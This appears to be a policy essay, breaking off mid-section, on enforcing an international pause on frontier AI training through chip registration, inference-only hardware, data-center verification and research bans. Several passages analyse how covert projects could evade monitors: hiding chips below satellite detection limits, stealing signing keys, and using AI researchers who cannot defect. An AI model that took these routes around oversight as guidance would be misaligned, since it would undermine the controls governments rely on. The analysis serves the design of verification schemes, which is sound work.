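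The draft measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Runs above 10²⁴ operations, the draft's "Strict Threshold", would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

These limits are far below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the Strict Threshold. GPT-6 Astra probably took several hundred times the threshold or more, judging by how many chips its training used and for how many months. The draft would therefore ban training even new models that are much weaker than those already in use. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because algorithms and data improve every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

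To enforce the thresholds, the draft bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so 16 of them perform 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate they would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the Strict Threshold. An owner could therefore do a small unapproved run without being noticed, but would struggle to do a forbidden one without linking many sites together.

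The draft has intelligence and law enforcement agencies search for existing chips. Registering only new chips would be simpler, and new production will soon exceed the existing stock, but Scher and colleagues reject this because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

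At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the registered chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later allow fewer inspections and a wider range of uses. If neither worked well enough, governments could demand full details of every job the chips run, or switch them off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls switching them off a last resort because it would also end the income from running existing models. Article VII of a draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would require governments to switch the chips off in that case. It would also allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which hamper training more than most inference.

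Chip controls don't stop algorithms from improving, so the draft also restricts research that advances general AI capabilities or makes monitoring harder. Specialized work, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Inspectors would check that approved medium-sized training runs used only methods from a permitted list, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues thought this was manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is weaker now because OpenAI's automated research intern can do some of their work, and nobody can interview every copy of it.

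Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. The draft treaty would take effect in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control treaties often have. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would fit near the beginning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the full treaty would give up benefits from better AI, end the US lead and expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors.

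The treaty also leaves a large stock of working AI chips in every major country. A government that abandoned the treaty could start training almost immediately. If the parties had instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give everyone else time to respond. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and relied on monitoring and enforcement to deal with the danger.

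### A pause built into the hardware

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, so that AI services could continue. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, writes that these chips could only run approved models and could not be used to advance the frontier even if someone stole or smuggled them.

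Krueger, one of the co-authors, had argued in an earlier post for dismantling the chip supply chain altogether. The new proposal would disrupt the industry much less because the factories would stay open. Governments would register the old chips at the start and phase them out as the factories made more inference-only chips. Some training could continue at "scientific preserves", a term three of the researchers use in Mint. These would be internationally governed sites with training-capable chips, where scientists would have to declare their work and do it openly.

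The philosopher Wesley Holliday, another co-author, told the science magazine Nautilus that the pause might last "maybe 10 years". According to the commentary in Mint, it could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. Ten years is therefore an estimate of how long hardware controls could hold back progress, and nothing in the plan would make it safe to end the pause then.

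### Good at inference, bad at training

To produce a fragment of text, a chip must read all the weights it needs from memory and perform about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. Weights commonly take up two bytes each, so the chip performs about one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so almost all of its arithmetic capacity sits idle when it serves a single user. Companies reduce this waste by serving many users at once. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) concludes that mainstream graphics processors have too much arithmetic capacity and too little memory for generating text. A chip with less arithmetic capacity and more memory could be cheaper to run and worse at training.

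Training starts with the same calculation, but the computer then works backward from the model's error to correct each weight. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, instead of two. It also needs far more memory. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight needs about one terabyte to run. Training it with a common method takes around 16 terabytes, or 16 bytes per weight, to keep track of the corrections, plus space for intermediate results.

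Holliday says that an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations that training requires. A designer could store the weights in memory that the chip cannot rewrite, support only very coarse arithmetic, fix the order of operations, or make the links between chips too slow for thousands of them to work together. Using only one of these restrictions would leave room for workarounds. Slow links, for example, do little to stop someone from training a small model on a few chips.

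Companies already sell chips specialized for inference, but most weren't designed to prevent training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Sohu and chips from Groq and Amazon as examples, and warns that people could probably adapt some inference chips for training without much effort. One engineer has described adapting Amazon's Inferentia this way. The paper suggests that chips with an inflexible order of operations may already be poor enough at training to serve as inference-only chips, although a government would work much harder than a hobbyist to overcome their limits.

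Customers also want flexible chips that can run next year's models from any developer. For example, OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom have developed an inference chip called Jalapeño, and OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, disputes the belief that it is optimized only for OpenAI's models (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A pause would need chips that can't run those future models, and governments would have to require the restrictions because few buyers would choose them.

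The most rigid option is to build a model's weights into the circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at Chinese institutes and the chip company Cambricon, proposes this to save energy. Such chips already exist, but they have been hard to sell because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A long pause would remove that problem, but any dangerous flaw in the model would also be built into the chip. If someone found a jailbreak like the one in Fable, owners might have to replace the chip or add an outside filter.

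A more flexible chip could load weights from memory but accept only those with a digital signature from a regulator. This would allow repairs, but someone who stole the signing key or defeated the check could run any model that fitted the chip.

Restricting inference-only chips to approved models would make covert training harder, as well as improving safety. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, in which the model attempts tasks. If inference-only chips could run any model, a covert project could use them for these attempts and would need training chips only to update the weights, so it would have far fewer chips to hide. If every inference-only chip ran only approved weights, none could run the newly updated model, and the project would have to do all the work on hidden hardware.

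### Progress without a large training run

AI capabilities could still grow even with a perfect inference-only chip. The basic design doesn't limit how many chips factories make, so a country could run ten times as many copies of Astra, or let each copy work ten times as long on a problem. Developers could also give existing models better tools and organize them into larger teams. Scher and colleagues saw an early version of this problem in OpenAI's o-series, models from 2024 and 2025 that improved their answers by reasoning for longer. They warned that their agreement relied on capability continuing to depend on large training runs.

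The more serious concern is that approved models could work on AI research. Holliday says that inference-only chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through training new models, whether a person or an AI attempted the training. That is correct, but an approved model could still look for a more efficient training algorithm, which would most benefit a covert project with few chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once AI could substantially automate its own development, controls would have to cover inference as well as training, and would be more invasive. AI already does a growing share of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a pause that began now would probably need rules about what approved models may be asked to do. The hardwired pause makes large training runs much harder, but it still needs the research limits that make the Scher draft so intrusive.

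### Hiding a run the size of Astra's

A pause is easier to enforce if breaking it requires a huge data center. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a site in Texas larger than New York's Central Park. A violator would also have to explain what the chips were doing, because an inspector visiting a data center of that size would expect to find customers paying for its output.

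If Astra used exactly 100,000 chips, the training job took between 400,000 and 600,000 chip-months (the number of chips multiplied by the number of months). The table shows how long hidden groups of similar chips would need to repeat that job or do one ten times as large. It assumes that algorithms don't improve, chips never break down, and small groups are as efficient as large ones.

| Hidden chips | Time to match Astra's training | Time for ten times as much |
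|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 to 50 years | 330 to 500 years |
| 10,000 | 3.3 to 5 years | 33 to 50 years |
| 100,000 | 4 to 6 months | 3.3 to 5 years |

Krueger writes that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. Suppose the world had 10 million chips like those that trained Astra. Missing 0.1% would leave 10,000 hidden, enough to train another Astra during a ten-year pause, but the cheater would gain little, since everyone could already use the first one. If governments found only 99%, 100,000 chips would stay hidden, enough for a run ten times as large within five years. A search that missed one chip in a hundred would therefore have failed, even though the pause would look almost complete.

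These figures are too reassuring in one respect, because a covert project could start from an existing model. A government could take a finished model from one of its own companies, or steal one, and train it further with more reinforcement learning. That could produce a somewhat better model with much less computing than the original training run. Fithian's comparison is therefore stronger for training a new generation of model than for improving an existing one.

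### China's own supply chain

Because the supply chain is concentrated, some people hope that the United States and its allies could impose a pause on China. China has tried hard to avoid this. The Shanghai company SMEE makes older types of lithography machine, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC manufactures AI processors for Huawei without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Fithian says that China has come closer than any other country to having the whole supply chain within its borders, but that it still depends on foreign components and isn't very close to finishing. He estimates that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone.

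That shortage makes a secret Chinese project on the scale of Astra difficult now, but it is weaker evidence about what will be possible by the end of a ten-year pause. Fithian attributes China's effort partly to the restrictions that shut it out, so tighter controls could speed up the work that eventually makes them useless. China also has leverage over the supply chain because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which the three researchers in Mint list among the materials a pause could control.

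Holliday says the group studied a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other has done so. In terms of the payoff tables, the plan is for two players in an assurance game. Krueger's promise of a pause "without trusting China" is easy to misread as a pause without China's consent. Fithian thinks controls could greatly slow development by a superpower determined to keep scaling up in the open, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder.

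The United States could stop first and hope that China followed. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might then catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, also puts China six or seven months behind. But it estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't copy US companies' methods, learn from their models or use techniques they had already tested. A US halt would take away that help, so catching up might take longer than the present gap suggests, though even twice as long would be a small part of ten years.

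### Who would pay

Very large sums depend on continued growth. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $700 billion, most of it for AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for compute worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August. Many of these commitments last for years, and the paper concludes that the investors behind them won't let the companies slow down.

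Neither figure is the cost of a pause, because much of the money pays for land, buildings and power supplies that inference-only chips could also use. TSMC would still have chips to make, and the memory companies might do well, since inference needs so much memory. Nvidia has more to lose because its lead in connecting chips is worth most in training. If the switch preserved two-thirds of the four companies' spending, they would still spend over $230 billion a year less, which would hurt suppliers, construction firms and their lenders.

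Krueger says that the plan would not tank the US economy. This is plausible for companies' income from existing models, which could keep growing as more people used the models, and chips designed for one model might make each answer cheaper. It is less plausible for share prices, which partly reflect investors' hopes for much better models. Those hopes also justify part of the current construction, so investors would probably cut back before the first inference-only chip left the factory.

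If nobody may train a new frontier model, the companies that own the approved ones will have no new competitors. The three researchers in Mint warn that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. Price controls or compulsory licensing could limit their profits, but a company that earned most of its income from a protected model would still have a strong interest in prolonging the pause, whether or not the danger remained.

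### The years before the new chips arrive

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of making inference-only chips as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years. Replacing the existing stock would take longer, because data center operators commonly plan to use chips for about five or six years. If the first inference-only chips appeared after two years and operators then replaced the old ones over five, some training-capable chips would remain in use for the first seven years of a ten-year pause. Governments could shorten this by buying the old chips and scrapping them early, but they would be paying for hardware that still worked.

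Governments would also have to decide whether factories should keep making training-capable chips until the replacements were ready. If production stopped at once, demand for AI services would soon exceed the supply of computing power, and prices would rise. If it continued, it would add to the stock of chips that governments had to register and remove. Stopping at once is safer, but voters and industry would accept continued production more readily.

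Fithian accepts that the existing chips would need supervision during the change and that the tools for this are still being developed. He thinks the tools' weaknesses are tolerable because frontier training runs are so large. So for its first several years, the hardwired pause would work much like the Scher treaty. Ordinary AI chips would run in ordinary data centers, and inspectors would try to tell from the outside whether any were training a new model.

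## Checking that nobody is training in secret

Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. It requires both distinguishing data centers that train new models from those that only run existing models and making sure that no data centers exist beyond those already known. The work has five steps.

| Step | What people examine | Who does it | Readiness | What it cannot show |
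|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Owners' lists of chips and addresses | Owners, through their governments | Needs laws, not inventions | Anything left off the list |
| Check the lists | Factory output, sales, customs papers, building permits | Auditors from both sides | Possible now, with access to company records | Where a resold chip is today |
| Monitor declared chips | Network traffic, power use, samples of the work | Inspectors with devices on site | Small prototypes | What undeclared chips are doing |
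| Look for undeclared chips | Heat, electricity, buildings, people | Mainly intelligence agencies | Works for large sites | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Respond to a finding | The evidence and the suspect's explanation | Governments | No agreed procedure | Whether a breach was deliberate |

### Declarations and receipts

Most of the world's AI compute would be easy to declare. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, who wrote it, think about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centers that governments could list, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

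Auditors would check the list against what the factories made and the sellers sold. Outsiders have already done a rough version of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It knew less about where the chips were. It had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them, although it had looked only for large buildings.

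Kokotajlo's team estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They would start with the giant data centers, which are hard to hide, then use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find the rest. The team expects governments to raise the share from 78% to roughly 98.5% by demanding records that Epoch couldn't see. The estimate therefore assumes that the records are accurate and that both governments let auditors follow them without restriction.

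Smuggled chips cast doubt on that assumption. Six news outlets reported evidence that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). One smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China over about three years. Together they were worth $13.4 million, which would buy fewer than 300 chips at the smuggler's price. If the press reports are even roughly right, those records captured a tiny part of the trade.

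Bigger purchases leave more traces. Bloomberg found that local authorities in western China had approved 39 data centers meant to hold more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. About 80,500 of the chips were meant for one site in Xinjiang. The permits revealed the plan, but not whether the chips ever arrived.

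### Watching the chips at work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need evidence of what the chips are doing, preferably without reading the owner's secrets. Several designs start by monitoring the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from researchers at Oxford, proposes a gateway device where a data center connects to the outside world. The device copies all the traffic and turns each piece into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, so the inspector can receive the timestamped hashes while the owner keeps the data.

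Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the data behind them. A sealed computer confirms that the data match the hashes and then repeats the declared work. If the owner says a reply came from an approved model answering a particular prompt, running that model on that prompt should give the same reply. A model in training would give a different one, because its weights keep changing.

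Random checks are effective because the inspector needs only one mismatch. If 1% of the traffic comes from forbidden work, a single check will probably miss it, but the chance that 500 checks all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. If only 0.1% is forbidden, 500 checks will miss it about 61% of the time, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. These figures hold only if all the traffic passes through the device and repeating the work reliably gives the same answer. Checking the cables would also miss computing that sends nothing out, so engineers are working on power measurements and on ways to prove that someone has wiped a chip's memory.

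Chips could instead report on themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two existing technologies for this. Attestation lets a processor prove to an outsider that it is a genuine Nvidia chip with current security updates, and confidential computing extends this proof to the code running in a protected area of the chip. But a Chinese inspector would then have to trust a chip designed in California, and an American inspector might have to trust one from Huawei. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that rivals will probably never trust the same chip, although they can agree to physical inspection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore describes a system that doesn't need mutually trusted chips. The system keeps its security-critical parts very simple and separate from the fast processors that repeat the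 computation.

None of this is ready to verify compliance with a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also from Oxford, concluded that governments could verify compliance with data center rules within a few years if they made a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology in *AI 2040* would take one to two years. The hardware firm Amodo Design is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 processors, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Amodo reviewed 17 engineering tasks its approach requires and found that most had not started or were behind schedule, according to *Fides*, an open-source test version of the network device.

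The startup Lucid Computing is testing how well such devices withstand deliberate attack. A government-funded team attacks the methods in a research cluster and publishes the results, including the failures. Lucid explains in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* that it wants to learn which combinations survive and at what cost. The results will be better evidence of readiness than a demonstration by the builders, but the tests cover only a few racks, while training Astra took 100,000 processors.

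The devices themselves look cheap. Kokotajlo's team expects the first round of hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. If the four largest cloud companies spent their entire 2026 capital budgets of about $700 billion on data centers, monitoring would add $0.7 billion to $7 billion a year. The low figure depends on nearly all the compute being in large sites, where one installation covers many chips, and on the prototypes working at full scale.

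Slower computing could cost more than the devices themselves, since a slowdown of 5% would waste several times what they cost. Large groups of chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding can make two runs of the same program differ slightly. For inspectors to repeat a run, owners would have to remove those differences or allow for them. One critic, commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* on the forum LessWrong, called doing this for every training run and program "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare". The burden would also fall on honest users and encourage them to keep serious work off monitored machines.

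An indefinite pause would be easier to check than the case this critic has in mind. Nobody would be training new frontier models, and data centers would mostly run a short list of approved ones. Engineers could make those few models reproducible once and leave them unchanged for years. The critic accepts that this has already been shown to work for one model's inference. Pacing rules, which would allow large training runs at a limited speed, are much harder to check this way.

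### Finding what nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They split this into three problems: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They compared eight published proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellites. Two have no measure for finding hidden sites, and only one, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, requires owners to move their chips into monitored facilities.

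That neglect matters because finding hidden chips is the part of the problem that gets harder as violations require less compute. Inspectors can watch a monitored chip whether it belongs to a group of 100 or 100,000, and if the monitoring fails they can have the power cut. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track every chip, or stop production as a last resort. But inspectors can find a hidden building only if it produces detectable signs, and small ones don't. The table gives the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think each method stops working, measured in H100s or the equivalent in other chips.

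| Hidden chips | Power use | Visible from outside | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Mostly work | Show the load, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines look similar |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much less reliable | Up to 30,000 known data centers are candidates |
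| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Nothing distinctive to see | Millions of businesses use as much |

The methods also need different kinds of permission. A satellite can photograph any country without its permission, and arms control treaties from SALT I to New START barred the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring. But a government can close its airspace to aircraft, and only a cooperative utility will share its electricity records.

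The evidence for the 10,000-chip boundary is thin. It comes largely from one program that searched satellite images, found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to disguise the buildings in this search. They conclude that if a government actively hid its chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

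How small a site enforcers must be able to find depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals limit the computing used in a single training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ operations, and two others allow up to 10²⁷. At half their top speed, 100 H100s would pass the low limit in less than eight months, while even 10,000 would need more than six years to pass the high one. Enforcers could therefore rely mostly on satellites under the high limit, but under the low one they would have to find chips housed in shipping containers. However, the high limit would probably permit another Astra, which would defeat much of the purpose of a pause.

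### What the missing 1.5% could do

If the world holds 20 million comparable chips, close to Epoch's count, and governments find 98.5% of them, 300,000 stay hidden.

GPT-4 needed about 25,000 chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and the largest cluster in the world in 2025 had roughly 200,000, judging by a comparison in IFP's *The H20 Problem*. If training Astra took 100,000 chips four to six months, 300,000 similar chips in one place could repeat that training run in two months or less, and complete one ten times as large in 13 to 20 months.

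Kokotajlo's team still calculates that a covert project on this scale would take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, and to gain a decisive advantage from it. One reason is that developers need computing for huge numbers of experiments and failed attempts, as well as for the final training run. As an invented example, suppose that getting from today's models to a decisive system takes as much computing as 3 million chips perform in a year. A project with 300,000 chips would need ten years. The same division applies to any estimate.

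The other reason is that in *AI 2040*, legal projects keep advancing under supervision with nearly all the world's chips, and Kokotajlo argues that a covert project couldn't keep pace with them. Under an indefinite pause, a cheater would only have to pass the point where everyone else stopped, and every improvement after that would widen its lead. The same 300,000 hidden chips are therefore more dangerous under a pause than under the plan the estimate was made for.

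Estimates of how many chips a cheater could hide are very uncertain. According to comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the team is 80% confident that a Chinese project that began diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% in the example is slightly above that range, but the team expects the world to have many more chips by the time a deal begins. Its median estimate for the covert project is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, five times the number in the example, before allowing for the chance of later detection. Team members disagreed about these numbers while writing the plan, and they describe their remaining uncertainty as substantial.

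Better algorithms could shorten a secret project more than a few extra chips would. The project that needs ten years with 300,000 chips would need only about three if its researchers doubled the efficiency of their methods every year.

### Verifying a limit on research

A ban on better algorithms is much harder to check than a ban on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or with around 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s can do in about three days. Both amounts are below the limits in the draft treaty that Scher wrote with colleagues, so roughly half of the innovations could have come from equipment that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

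Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, and several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. Someone with a promising idea must therefore eventually test it on more hardware, which risks exposing the work to inspectors. Scher sees particular value in reviewing the code of every training run on large declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. This review would keep a secret group from using the world's biggest machines to exploit a new method, though it wouldn't stop the group from discovering one.

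Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are aimed at covert projects, 12 at known organizations such as OpenAI, five at the use of declared chips, and three at stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Many have precedents. For example, US nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and AI companies could have them too. Automated tools could scan a company's code and flag only possible violations, so that no foreign inspector would have to see the rest, but both sides would have to trust the tools.

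Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to help most in detecting covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. Such a scheme is one of the few measures on the list that governments could set up quickly, and it poses very little threat to ordinary people's privacy. Governments could also use polygraphs, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

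A ban would reduce research even if inspectors caught few offenders, because most companies obey the law, investors avoid illegal projects, and few people have the skills. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The drop could easily be smaller if a government runs a secret program and protects the people in it.

Secret projects would be even harder to detect once AI systems can do AI research. A covert project today needs chips, which are hard to move, and skilled people, who may talk. Scher points out that with AI systems doing the research, it would need only chips. There would be no human researchers to defect or reveal the project. Companies could scan what users ask their models to do and block forbidden research, as they already do for other dangerous requests. But running a model takes relatively few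 chips, so scanning would give high confidence that no forbidden research was happening only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster in the world. Secret data centers are therefore the hardest problem for limits on research as well as limits on training.

Some of these powers could do serious harm if abused. Scher warns that a government could use searches and monitoring of researchers' computers to suppress legitimate science or political opponents.

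### What inspection gives away

Allowing inspections reassures a rival but can also reveal secrets to it. A developer has at least three kinds of secrets to protect: the weights of its models, its methods, and its customers' data. They need different protection because they differ so much in size. Limiting how fast an inspector's equipment can send out data protects weights well but does little to protect methods, which can be described in far less data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits a second, copying it would take about 250 years, while sending a one-page, 3,000-character description of a new training method would take 24 seconds.

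Designers of monitoring equipment try to limit what it reveals by giving the inspector hashes instead of data and by letting each side watch the other's devices. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes that the owner of a data center copy every bit the inspector's device sends out and repeat the device's calculations, to confirm that it did only what both sides had agreed and sent nothing beyond the evidence. The security services on both sides would still have to approve foreign hardware inside a building that may hold a country's most valuable technology.

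*AI 2040* proposes giving up most secrecy about training methods. According to 80,000 Hours, companies would publish how they train models and what happens in their research clusters, but conversations with customers would stay private. Outside scientists could then find dangerous practices, and rivals would have less need to spy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes other parts of the plan but supports broad public knowledge of how companies train AI, because people can't judge a technology whose workings are secret.

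But a secret project can read published research too. A member of the *AI 2040* team acknowledges in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* that, unlike compute, algorithms spread to covert projects. The plan therefore tries to make progress by using more chips while limiting new algorithms. Scher instead proposes that developers guard their existing methods and data, so that a covert project starts as far behind as possible.

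Under an indefinite pause, keeping methods secret is safer than publishing them. The openness in *AI 2040* helps safety research on models that companies are still improving. Under a pause there would be no new frontier models to study, and each published improvement would mostly help whoever was still training. Developers could publish what they know about testing and controlling existing models and show the rest only to inspectors, although the two kinds of knowledge are not always easy to separate.

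### After an alarm

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should happen after secret training is detected, or how the United States and China would confirm that each was enforcing the rules at home. Both gaps would matter from the first week, because this kind of monitoring produces false alarms.

Suppose one in 1,000 declared sites is breaking the rules, and monitoring catches 95% of violators but also flags 1% of honest sites. Among 1,000 sites, it would flag about ten honest ones and usually the violator, so a given alarm would have only about a 9% chance of being real. A government that treated every alarm as a breach would destroy the agreement over faulty equipment, while one used to false alarms might dismiss the real one.

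Inspectors should collect more evidence before accusing anyone. They could ask for an explanation, rerun more of the site's work and then visit. If doubts remained, the owner could switch the chips off while inspectors confirmed that they stayed off. This works for declared sites because the inspectors are already there. A suspicious undeclared building is harder to check because the government that controls it can refuse entry. A government that refuses might be hiding an AI project, a weapons laboratory or nothing at all.

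*What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that every instrument in *AI 2040* depends on someone's judgment under extreme pressure. An official has to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or a secret project, and may have strong reasons to prefer the first explanation. The essay proposes a code of conduct for such officials, but this seems a weak remedy if the president doesn't want to hear bad news. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but contains no procedures for making decisions. Rules agreed beforehand, such as a deadline for explaining an alarm and automatic access if the explanation fails, would leave less to officials' judgment in a crisis.

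The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The other member has no right to refuse, but no country has ever demanded such an inspection.

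## How long a pause could hold

Inspectors who could enforce a pause in its first year might be unable to by its fifth, even if nobody had cheated. Chips accumulate and methods improve, so a secret project that was once too small to matter can become dangerous. The leaders who signed the agreement also leave office, and their successors may not want it.

### Growing compute

If the world's compute doubles every six months, it would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, during a five-year pause. Research would speed up by less, because researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next, and many of the extra experiments would duplicate each other. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, research would be 32 times faster by the end of the pause. Work that took a year at the start would then take about 11 days.

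This accumulated computing power is the compute overhang, and its size depends heavily on what the agreement allows. If compute doubled only every two years, it would grow less than sixfold in five years, and research speed would increase by a factor of about 2.4. A hardwired pause would shrink the stock of chips that can train frontier models. The factor of 1,024 applies to a pause that stops training while companies keep building ordinary data centers rapidly, though investors might refuse to fund that construction.

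### Better algorithms

Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they lower the compute a given capability requires. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose training Astra took 500 times as many operations as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. If the required compute fell by a factor of 3 each year, someone could train an equally capable model within the limit after nearly six years. If it fell by a factor of 60, they could do so after about 18 months.

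Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, which satellites tend to miss. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics processor could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten puts that point earlier, at the kind of hardware a university might own, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines of that size.

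The estimates describe years when researchers could work freely, and a research ban would slow them down. If effort fell to 10% of its earlier level, the top of Scher's guessed range, and progress fell in proportion, a ten-year pause would produce roughly as much improvement as one ordinary year. Even at the fastest estimate, training a model like Astra would then still take about eight times the compute the treaty allows. Progress could fall by less than effort, since a smaller field would duplicate less work. But a moderately effective research ban would add years to a pause, and without one, a limit on training runs might become useless within two years.

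People also disagree about where the improvements would come from. In the comments on the launch post for *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, one reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Another thought that researchers would probably discover a learning method efficient enough to be dangerous on modest hardware. This reader wanted to penalize the spread of new knowledge about AI and to keep US and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories at all times. A third reader objected that, with officials in the laboratories, both governments would learn of any breakthrough and each could then use it in secret. The project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

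### How much warning a country would get

More chips and better methods both reduce the time a country has to react when a rival cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how quickly that time could run out. Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

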